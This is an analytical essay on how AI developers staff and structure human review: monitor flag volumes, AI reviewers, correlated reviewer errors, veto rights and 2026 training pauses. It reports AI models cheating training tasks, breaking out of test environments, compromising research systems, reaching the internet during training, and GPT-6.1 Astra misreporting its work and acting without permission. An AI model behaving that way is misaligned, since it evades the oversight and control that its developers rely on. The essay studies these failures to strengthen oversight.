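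Agents also do much more than write code. About 30,000 of them were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. They made more than a billion decisions that month. At OpenAI, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work in the research organisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If an agent-workday is also eight hours and a person can check an hour of an agent's work in ten minutes, checking everything would take each researcher about four hours a day. Researchers also have to help the agents. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

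Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where it matters more directly for safety. The company writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the tasks because they were broken, rewarded cheating or had other faults, and put these back only after someone had fixed them.

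An experiment that Anthropic reported at the same time gives some idea of how unreviewed tasks can affect a model. Researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model behaved less badly before this training. Because the researchers used a high concentration of faulty tasks, the result doesn't show how many such tasks reviewers can safely miss in an ordinary training run.

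### Published staff numbers

Outsiders can't easily judge from published staff numbers whether a company has enough reviewers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. According to Anthropic, the move was temporary and also covered reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer. Many of the 150 had therefore probably gone back by the time the company disclosed the number on 31 August. Their security work included closing off network connections and reducing access to sensitive systems. This makes later incidents less likely, but it doesn't show how many people were available to read training tasks or transcripts.

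Microsoft's count of nearly 350 people working on responsible AI includes about 220 who did this work alongside another job. The total is equivalent to about 150 full-time staff if those 220 gave it a tenth of their time, and about 240 if they gave it half. OpenAI said that a quarter of its production engineers moved to securing its systems, but it didn't give a total. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, The Business Times reports. The company calls this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. But computing power is a poor substitute for a count of reviewers, since safety researchers can use a great deal of it without reviewing anything.

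Outsiders could learn more from how many hours a week qualified people spend on review, how many cases are waiting, and how long the oldest has waited. A company needs these figures anyway to know how close its reviewers are to full capacity.

### How many people does it take to read the flags?

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and a monitor flags 0.1% of them for a person to check. Checking those 1,000 cases at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 28 reviewers.

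Those 28 reviewers would be busy more than 99% of the time, so cases would queue for far too long. Reducing their busy time to 80% takes 35 reviewers. Agents also run at weekends, and reviewers take holidays. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the company has to employ about 58 to have 35 at work every day.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how much the monitor flags. Anthropic's billion decisions in August come to about 32 million a day. If a monitor sent 0.1% of them to people, and each took ten minutes to review, Anthropic would need about 900 reviewers at work each day, with no spare capacity. Its actual screening system blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 690 a day, which 19 people could review at the same pace. Such a low rate makes it practical for people to review every blocked action. But the rate alone doesn't show whether the agents rarely attempt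 anything harmful or the system rarely detects it when they do.

Even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations with customers catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose it catches 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take 300 people about six hours.

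False alarms also make it harder to recognise the real cases. If 10 of the 1,000 flagged actions in the staffing example are serious, a reviewer who reads 36 cases a day sees a serious one about every third day. A reviewer who dismissed every case without reading it would be right 99% of the time. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like screening luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading an agent's transcript is a different task, but if reviewers also missed 30% of serious cases, they would miss three of the ten every day.

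People who approve an agent's actions one at a time face the same difficulty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and that over time they stop paying close attention, which it calls "approval fatigue". The 93% doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may well deserve approval. Anthropic has better evidence from training its own models, where it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag. This should prevent some mistaken dismissals, but each dismissal will take longer, so the same reviewers will get through fewer flags.

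Planting serious cases among the real ones would show what share of serious cases reviewers miss. Reading twenty planted cases a day would take about three hours, roughly half of one reviewer's day. The planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, because serious cases would no longer be so rare.

### What can AI reviewers take over?

AI models already do a large part of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this tool retrospectively and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, so the tool is clearly useful as an addition to human review. The test can't show what would happen if the tool replaced human review, because it leaves out bugs that people caught and the tool might have missed. The one-third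 figure also doesn't measure how many false alarms the tool would have raised.

It is safer to use an AI reviewer to sort cases than to give final approval. It can read everything and put the most worrying cases first, so that people spend their six hours on those. Anthropic's system for customer conversations agrees with another classifier on 94% of high-priority cases and 78% of cases overall. If both systems overlook the same kind of harm, however, neither figure would reflect it.

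Somebody also has to check the cases that the AI reviewer ranked lowest or never flagged, using a random sample when there are too many to read. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because if 1% of cases were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In the example with a million actions a day, the 999,000 unflagged actions could still include almost 10,000 bad ones.

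| Random cases read, all clean | Error rate is below about | Bad cases that could remain among 999,000 | Reviewer days at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 833 |

Even these limits assume that the reader recognises every bad case. If readers notice only half of them, 300 clean samples put the error rate below 2%, not 1%. Sampling can therefore show whether an AI reviewer is making a common mistake, but it is unlikely to find a single disastrous action. A company gets more from the same effort if it samples most heavily where an error would do most damage. If only 20,000 of the million actions touch the outside network, 300 clean samples from those suggest that at most about 200 of them are bad. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally checked its evaluations only by having automated reviewers read a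 sample of transcripts afterwards. This saved work, but it couldn't have stopped a model that had already reached a real company's systems.

People who work with an AI reviewer also tend to rely on it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it, often after many false alarms. Anthropic's wrongly dismissed flags look like disuse. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted may be misuse, if developers assumed the AI tool had already done the review, though lack of time would explain them just as well.

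Even trained professionals can rely far too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong, and told them that an AI system had produced the suggestions. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their score also fell, from 82% to 46%. A safety reviewer who sees an AI tool's verdict before reading the case may do no better than these radiologists, and may have less time.

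One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This takes as long as a full human review, so a company could do it only for high-risk cases and a sample of the rest. Comparing the two judgements would show how often they differ, and someone could then check which was right. The comparison would not catch a fault that both the reviewer and the AI miss, which is more likely if the same model wrote and reviewed the work.

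### Comparing the remedies

The team described earlier can complete 10 reviews a day and receives 9.5 submissions a day, and a review takes two days on average. Adding a reviewer who could finish one review a day would cut that average to about 16 hours. Receiving one fewer submission a day would have the same effect. The two remedies differ mainly in how soon they work and what can go wrong.

Hiring helps most with cases that people won't trust to a machine, but it lengthens the queue at first. If the existing reviewers spend a tenth of their time training newcomers, their capacity drops from 10 reviews a day to 9, and the backlog grows by half a review a day, or 30 reviews over 60 working days. A company that starts hiring only once its reviewers are overloaded has therefore waited too long. Moving engineers from other work, as Anthropic did, is quicker, but they can take over only the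 work they already know how to do.

Asking for fewer submissions works if developers drop or repair weak ones before reviewers read them. During the April freeze, Anthropic told task owners to test and fix their training tasks, and it now requires those tasks to follow an agreed specification. A simple cap on the number of submissions would work badly, because developers could combine several changes into one large submission that takes just as long to read and is harder to understand.

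Sorting changes into risk tiers lets a company review the dangerous ones carefully and approve the rest with little or no scrutiny. This is probably the best use of scarce reviewers, provided the company sorts correctly. A development team in a hurry has reason to describe its change as minor, so someone outside the team should write the criteria and check a sample of changes from the lowest tier. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and tracking which code people no longer read. The company they studied ended up with a large unreviewed tier without planning it, as reviewers fell behind.

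AI review adds capacity faster than any other remedy and costs little per case. It is the only one that can keep up when agents take millions of actions a day, so the large developers will depend on it whatever its faults. People still have to check the AI reviewers and decide the hard cases. This takes fewer people than reading everything would, but they need more skill, and the work grows as the AI reviewers raise more flags.

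Slower development reduces the number of new submissions and gives reviewers time to work through the backlog. A freeze alone gives only temporary relief. With no new submissions, a team that finishes 10 reviews a day clears a backlog of 60 in six days. If 12 a day then start arriving, the backlog is back to 60 a month later. The relief from Anthropic's freeze was more likely to last because the company rebuilt its review process in the meantime, but its later admission about dismissed flags shows that the new process still let faults through.

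A company can also slow one project while the rest of its work speeds up. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra models because of their hacking abilities. Help Net Security reports that the processors allocated to these models fell by about 59% the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the reduction. Shifting work to less dangerous models may well have been worthwhile, but it did not necessarily reduce the total amount of work to review. To do that, a company would have to tie its pace to the review queue, for example by accepting no new training tasks while the oldest unread flag is more than two days old. Developers would then have a reason to want more reviewers, but also a reason to want flags closed quickly, so the company would still have to check how carefully reviewers were reading them.

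## Does a second approval catch what the first one missed?

Requiring two people to approve every change roughly doubles the work of reviewing, so a company needs more staff or has to accept longer queues. The benefit depends mostly on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Both must approve, or either may

The standard model comes from the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986). *The Architecture of Economic Systems* starts from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves, with a polyarchy, where one approval is enough.

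Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of sound changes and 20% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sound changes and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful ones get through. If either may approve, a change fails only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.1² = 99% of sound changes and 1 − 0.8² = 36% of harmful ones get through. Sah and Stiglitz later extended the analysis to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), working out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

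| Rule | Sound changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |

Requiring two approvals out of three reviewers produces fewer wrongful rejections and fewer missed harmful changes than a single reviewer, but takes three times the effort. With two reviewers, whether to require approval from both or from either one depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 routine code changes are harmful, wrongly rejecting a sound change loses its author an hour, and a harmful change that gets through takes ten hours to find and undo. If both reviewers must approve, they wrongly reject about 186 sound changes and let through about one harmful one, for a total loss of 194 hours. If either may approve, they reject 10 sound changes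 and let through 7 harmful ones, for a total loss of 82 hours.

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals to start a large training run, ten have a serious fault. Refusing a sound run loses a week, and letting a faulty one go ahead does damage equivalent to losing 50 weeks. Requiring both approvals loses about 37 weeks in total, while allowing a run to start with either one loses about 181.

In the routine example, requiring both approvals would become the better rule once a harmful change did more than about 28 hours' worth of damage. A change to the code that runs a monitor could easily do more damage than that, even if it looks as routine as the others.

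A rule requiring one approval can also be weaker in practice than on paper if a developer who gets a refusal can ask another colleague. Either of two reviewers can then let the change through, and 36% of harmful changes pass instead of 20%. To prevent this, the company has to keep the refusal attached to the change, so that either the next reviewer sees it or the reviewer who refused has to lift it.

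### When reviewers share a blind spot

Real reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose one harmful change in ten is of a kind that nobody at the company recognises, and each reviewer still passes 20% of harmful changes overall. The unrecognised kind then makes up half of the harmful changes each reviewer passes, and each passes only about 11% of the others. Two required approvals let through 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11% of harmful changes, almost three times the 4% that the company expected. A third reviewer lowers this only to about 10.1%, and no number of further reviewers gets it below 10%. Each added reviewer still rejects a tenth of the sound changes.

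Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't reveal the shared blind spot, because each would still miss 20% of the faults. The company would have to give two reviewers the same planted faults and count how many they both miss. Out of 100 faults, they should both miss about 4 if their mistakes are independent and about 11 if they share the blind spot. Even this test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

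Approvers who learned the job together tend to look for the same things, and two with the same manager may both know which objections are unwelcome. They may also rely on the same document. If whoever approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July had only a report that left out the agents' message board, a second approver with the same report would probably have agreed.

Two AI reviewers that run on the same model share blind spots, and switching one to a different model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair,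 from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A second model may therefore miss many of the mistakes that the first one missed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. People are likely to trust capable models with more of the reviewing, so the overlap in mistakes would grow as oversight came to rely more on those models.

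Taking a majority vote among several models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted. A company could instead send a change to a person whenever any model objects, which would keep a correct objection raised by only one model but also produce more false alarms.

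*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than AI models' do. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Exam questions and forecasts are quite different from training tasks, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how large the shared blind spot would be in a safety review, but they are a reason not to assume that reviewers' errors are independent.

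### What a second reader adds in cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is an unusually good setting for measuring what a second reviewer adds, because a patient's later history shows which readings were wrong. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each one without seeing the other's opinion. If either found the scan suspicious, the programme called the woman back for further tests, so in effect a scan needed both radiologists' approval to pass as clear.

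Of the 866 cancers found at screening or in the next two years, the first reader missed 250, or 29%. The second reader found 82 of those 250. Both readers missed the other 168, or 19% of the total, though staff who took the images caught six of these. If the second reader had been as good as the first and their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed only about 8%.

Under the blind-spot model, and again assuming equally good readers, these figures would mean that no reader would have found about 18% of the cancers. Some of these would be missed whatever the readers' habits or training, because the tumours grow between screenings and nobody can see them on the earlier image. The equivalent in AI development is a fault that no number of reviewers would find because it doesn't show in the material they receive.

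The second reader also raised 530 false alarms, or six to seven for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader. The extra invasive cancers were more often of the lowest grade, and some might never have made the patient ill. Coolen and colleagues still favour two readings. Radiologists account for less than a tenth of the cost of a screening examination, so a second reading adds little to it. That argument applies much better to a large training run, where an extra reviewer adds almost nothing to the cost, than to a small code change.

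Every radiologist in the study knew a colleague would read the same scan. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently if they were the only reader. If they would be more careful alone, the study overstates how much a second reader adds.

### When reviewers rely on each other

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and he gave three reasons.

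One risk of adding guards is that any of them might be working for the attackers. Sagan compared this to adding engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely that all of them stop but more likely that one catches fire. At an AI company, each extra reviewer likewise means one more account with access to the model or its training data.

Another is shirking, where people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Suppose a reviewer working alone passes 20% of harmful changes, but two reviewers who rely on each other pass 45% each. Together they let through about 20% (0.45²), so the company pays for two reviews but is no better protected than with one careful reviewer. If they each pass more than about 45%, one reviewer working alone would be safer. With the shared blind spot described earlier, that threshold drops to 40%.

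Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A developer might test a training task less thoroughly because two people will read it anyway. If adding a second, independent reviewer cuts the share of harmful changes that pass from 20% to 4%, developers would have to submit five times as many harmful changes to cancel the benefit. With the shared blind spot, fewer than twice as many would cancel it.

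The strength of these effects is unknown. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to reduce the effectiveness of the rest. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are only 76% effective, and six are useless. If each additional guard instead reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100%. Bunn noted that there were no public data to show which assumption is right.

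Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tried to go further with a computer simulation. In the conference version, he found that infiltrators could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse, but overcompensation alone did not backfire. The simulation mainly tests whether Sagan's reasoning is internally consistent, and can't show how much real guards shirk.

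Bunn also pointed out that a larger force has benefits that Sagan's example leaves out. It can follow a two-person rule, which requires two people to be present whenever one alone could cause a catastrophe. The military does this with nuclear weapons. The rule is partly meant to stop a dishonest person, and the second person can do that without being better at spotting mistakes. xAI's rule for changes to Grok's instructions could have served the same purpose if the company's system had enforced it.

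The Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, who writes on design and psychology, suspects that nobody noticed partly because so many people were checking. That is a guess, and a shared blind spot would explain the crash equally well. For example, if all the reviewers had compared the spacecraft with the same faulty drawing, even careful ones would have approved it.

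### Why hospital double-checks often achieve little

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. The first nurse usually told or showed the second what to expect, and such checks did not significantly reduce errors.

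*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes observations on children's wards, where requiring two signatures had led to a routine that was "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and some nurses saw no point in repeating the whole check for a familiar patient whose dose had not changed for days. They were probably right about most of those doses, and a reviewer who has seen fifty nearly identical training tasks will reason in the same way.

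Double-checking may still do some good. A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, a reduction of 29%, though the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. In a hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. The checks may not be the reason, because wards that double-check may differ in other ways. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies it covered had not recorded whether the checks were independent,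 so a finding of no benefit could mean either that the double-checking rule doesn't work or that staff didn't follow it.

### Getting more from the second approval

The easiest way to reduce shared mistakes is to choose reviewers who know different things. Suppose half of all harmful changes are security faults and half are training faults, and a company has a specialist in each. Each specialist misses 5% of the faults in their own field and 60% of those in the other. Alone, each misses 32.5% of harmful changes, compared with 20% for a generalist. But if both must approve and their mistakes are otherwise independent, only 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% get through, compared with 11% for the two generalists with a shared blind spot. Each specialist still has to read the whole change, because if the security specialist skips the training part, a training fault gets only one review.

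Reviewers also need separate evidence. In the hospital version, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order without asking what the first nurse found. For a training run, one approver could read the developers' safety case while the other reads a sample of the model's attempts and the monitor's flags. The second approver might then notice something the safety case leaves out.

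Both approvers should write down a judgement before they talk, though the evidence for this is weaker than the advice makes it sound. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared mammogram readings for 1,119,191 women in England. The software hid the first reader's opinion from the second in about a third of cases. When the first reader wanted further tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the opinion was hidden and 33.0% of the time if it was visible. Some second readers therefore seem to have gone along with the first reader's call for further tests.

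A safety reviewer who goes along with a colleague's approval would be more dangerous. In cancer screening, Cooper and colleagues found that seeing the first reader's approval had almost no effect on the second reader. When the first reader had cleared a woman at her first screening, the second raised an alarm in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not the first opinion was visible. Hiding opinions also made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. The comparison is mostly between different screening centres, which may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first opinion and 76% when they could. It takes a second reviewer only a minute or two to record a judgement before seeing the first, so this is probably worth doing even if the benefit is small.

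Finally, one named person should be responsible for the decision. Two approvers can each believe that the other is doing the real checking, so the person responsible has to ask what each of them read and what neither did. None of the screening or nursing results above tests this directly, so the case for it rests on Sagan's argument about shirking. Having one person responsible also helps when the reviewers disagree. Every English screening centre in the study had a procedure for settling disagreements, using a further reader or a group. Without such a procedure, a developer can choose the more favourable opinion, and either reviewer alone can let the change through.

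## Who can stop a training run or a release?

A reviewer's refusal to approve a change protects nobody if the developers can make it anyway. Company policies often assign a person or committee to "review" or "oversee" a decision without specifying whether they can stop it. Both words can refer to several different rights.

### Advising, delaying, vetoing and appealing

If a committee has a right to advise, the decision-maker must hear its advice before deciding but can reject it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this right over releases. A right to delay lets its holder hold up work for a fixed time or until something happens, such as a repeated test. A veto is a refusal that the people doing the work can't override. A right of appeal lets whoever lost the argument take it to someone more senior.

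The power to delay or veto can be stronger or weaker than its name suggests. A one-week delay just before a launch may hurt a company as much as a refusal. A veto that the chief executive can quickly lift is little more than advice. Who can appeal also matters. If developers can appeal against a refusal but reviewers can't appeal against an approval, appeals can only increase the number of approvals.

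Suppose a reviewer and a research lead disagree on Friday evening about whether a grader rewards cheating, and the executive who could settle it is away until Monday. Whichever side is favoured by the default, whether that is to continue or stop training, has no reason to hurry. If training continues, the model spends more than sixty hours learning from the disputed grader. Going back to Friday's checkpoint would then mean discarding that training, so the research lead's case for carrying on becomes stronger without any new evidence. If training stops, expensive processors stand idle all weekend and the reviewer comes under pressure to give in.

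Workers and team leaders on Toyota's assembly lines settle such questions within a minute or so. In *The Toyota Way* (2004), Jeffrey Liker describes how any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a more experienced team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that section, then stops unless the leader has cancelled the call. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts works in much the same way.

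METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

### Formal and real authority

Even a reviewer with a veto may have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project, and each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed,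 the boss accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

Suppose the boss is an overseer and the subordinate is a developer, with *E* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.9. The overseer decides from her own knowledge in 30% of cases. In (1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 63% of cases she accepts the developer's choice, so the developer in effect makes those decisions, although the overseer has the formal right to refuse in every case. In the remaining 7%, neither knows enough to proceed.

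An overseer with too much to read loses real authority even if her formal powers stay the same. If her workload doubles and *E* falls to 0.15, the developer's share rises to about 77%. If she gets more time and *E* rises to 0.6, the share falls to 36%. But Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate whose boss often overrules him has less reason to investigate. If *e* fell to 0.7 as a result, neither the overseer nor the developer would be informed in 12% of cases.

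The model's assumption that an uninformed boss does well to trust her subordinate is doubtful when the developer wants to meet a launch date and outsiders would suffer the harm. The overseer could instead refuse whatever she doesn't understand. With *E* at 0.3, she would at first refuse 70% of proposals. No company would tolerate that for long, but it would give developers a strong reason to explain their work to her. Because they would choose what to explain, she would still need some way to inspect the work herself.

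### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, a pattern known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

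Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone, and chose to launch it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

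The testers could only advise, and the launch would go ahead unless someone found a good enough reason to stop it. In Aghion and Tirole's model a person is either informed or not, but these testers knew something they couldn't prove. An executive can check user ratings herself but has to take a tester's unease on trust. The rules also made it harder for the testers to stop the launch, because the tests that could block it mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress.

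OpenAI afterwards promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. These changes gave testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not say who could block a launch because of those doubts.

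In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because of how the model behaved. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

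Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI also wanted the model not to become lazy when it met an obstacle, which she described as a trade-off with staying within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, so a company that looked only at how many tasks it completed might well have released it.

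Jain explained the decision publicly, but the reports attribute it to OpenAI without naming the person or committee responsible. It is therefore unclear whether Jain could have stopped the release if her superiors in research had wanted it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the Journal did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

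OpenAI seems to have applied the rule it adopted in 2025, since deception now counted against a launch. But the decision was also easier than the one in 2025, when the test results were good and only some testers had doubts. This time the tests themselves showed a decline. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. It stopped only the release, and hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions.

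### Stopping work during training

OpenAI interrupted development several times in the summer of 2026. The first case began before the Hugging Face attack became public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that, in internal use, did things the existing tests had not caught. The company paused employees' access and later partly restored it.

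The wider pauses began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems and, as Help Net Security reports, shut down a service that training relied on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the next six weeks.

| When | What stopped | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Frontier models running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in research clusters | One workload at a time, under stricter isolation |
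| Two weeks after the attack came to light | RL training of the latest models intended for release | After OpenAI had secured its research environments and extended monitoring |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | As staff moved each workload to an environment that met them, safety research first |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | After smaller runs and new safety and security requirements |
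| After 20 September | Training, testing and other use of the most capable models with tools | Once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. The large run restarted ten days later, but on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI uses "we" throughout its published accounts, so they don't show who ordered these stops. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the August announcement as keeping a commitment to intervene when models' abilities advance faster than the company can make them safe. He has the formal authority to order such a pause, but he may have approved a proposal from his research or security staff.

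The Astra pause has a clearer basis. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It announced restrictions the next day, without waiting for proof that the model was over the threshold, which took until 1 September. If the rule had been to continue until someone proved the danger, Astra would have trained for more than three weeks without the extra protection.

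In September, a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

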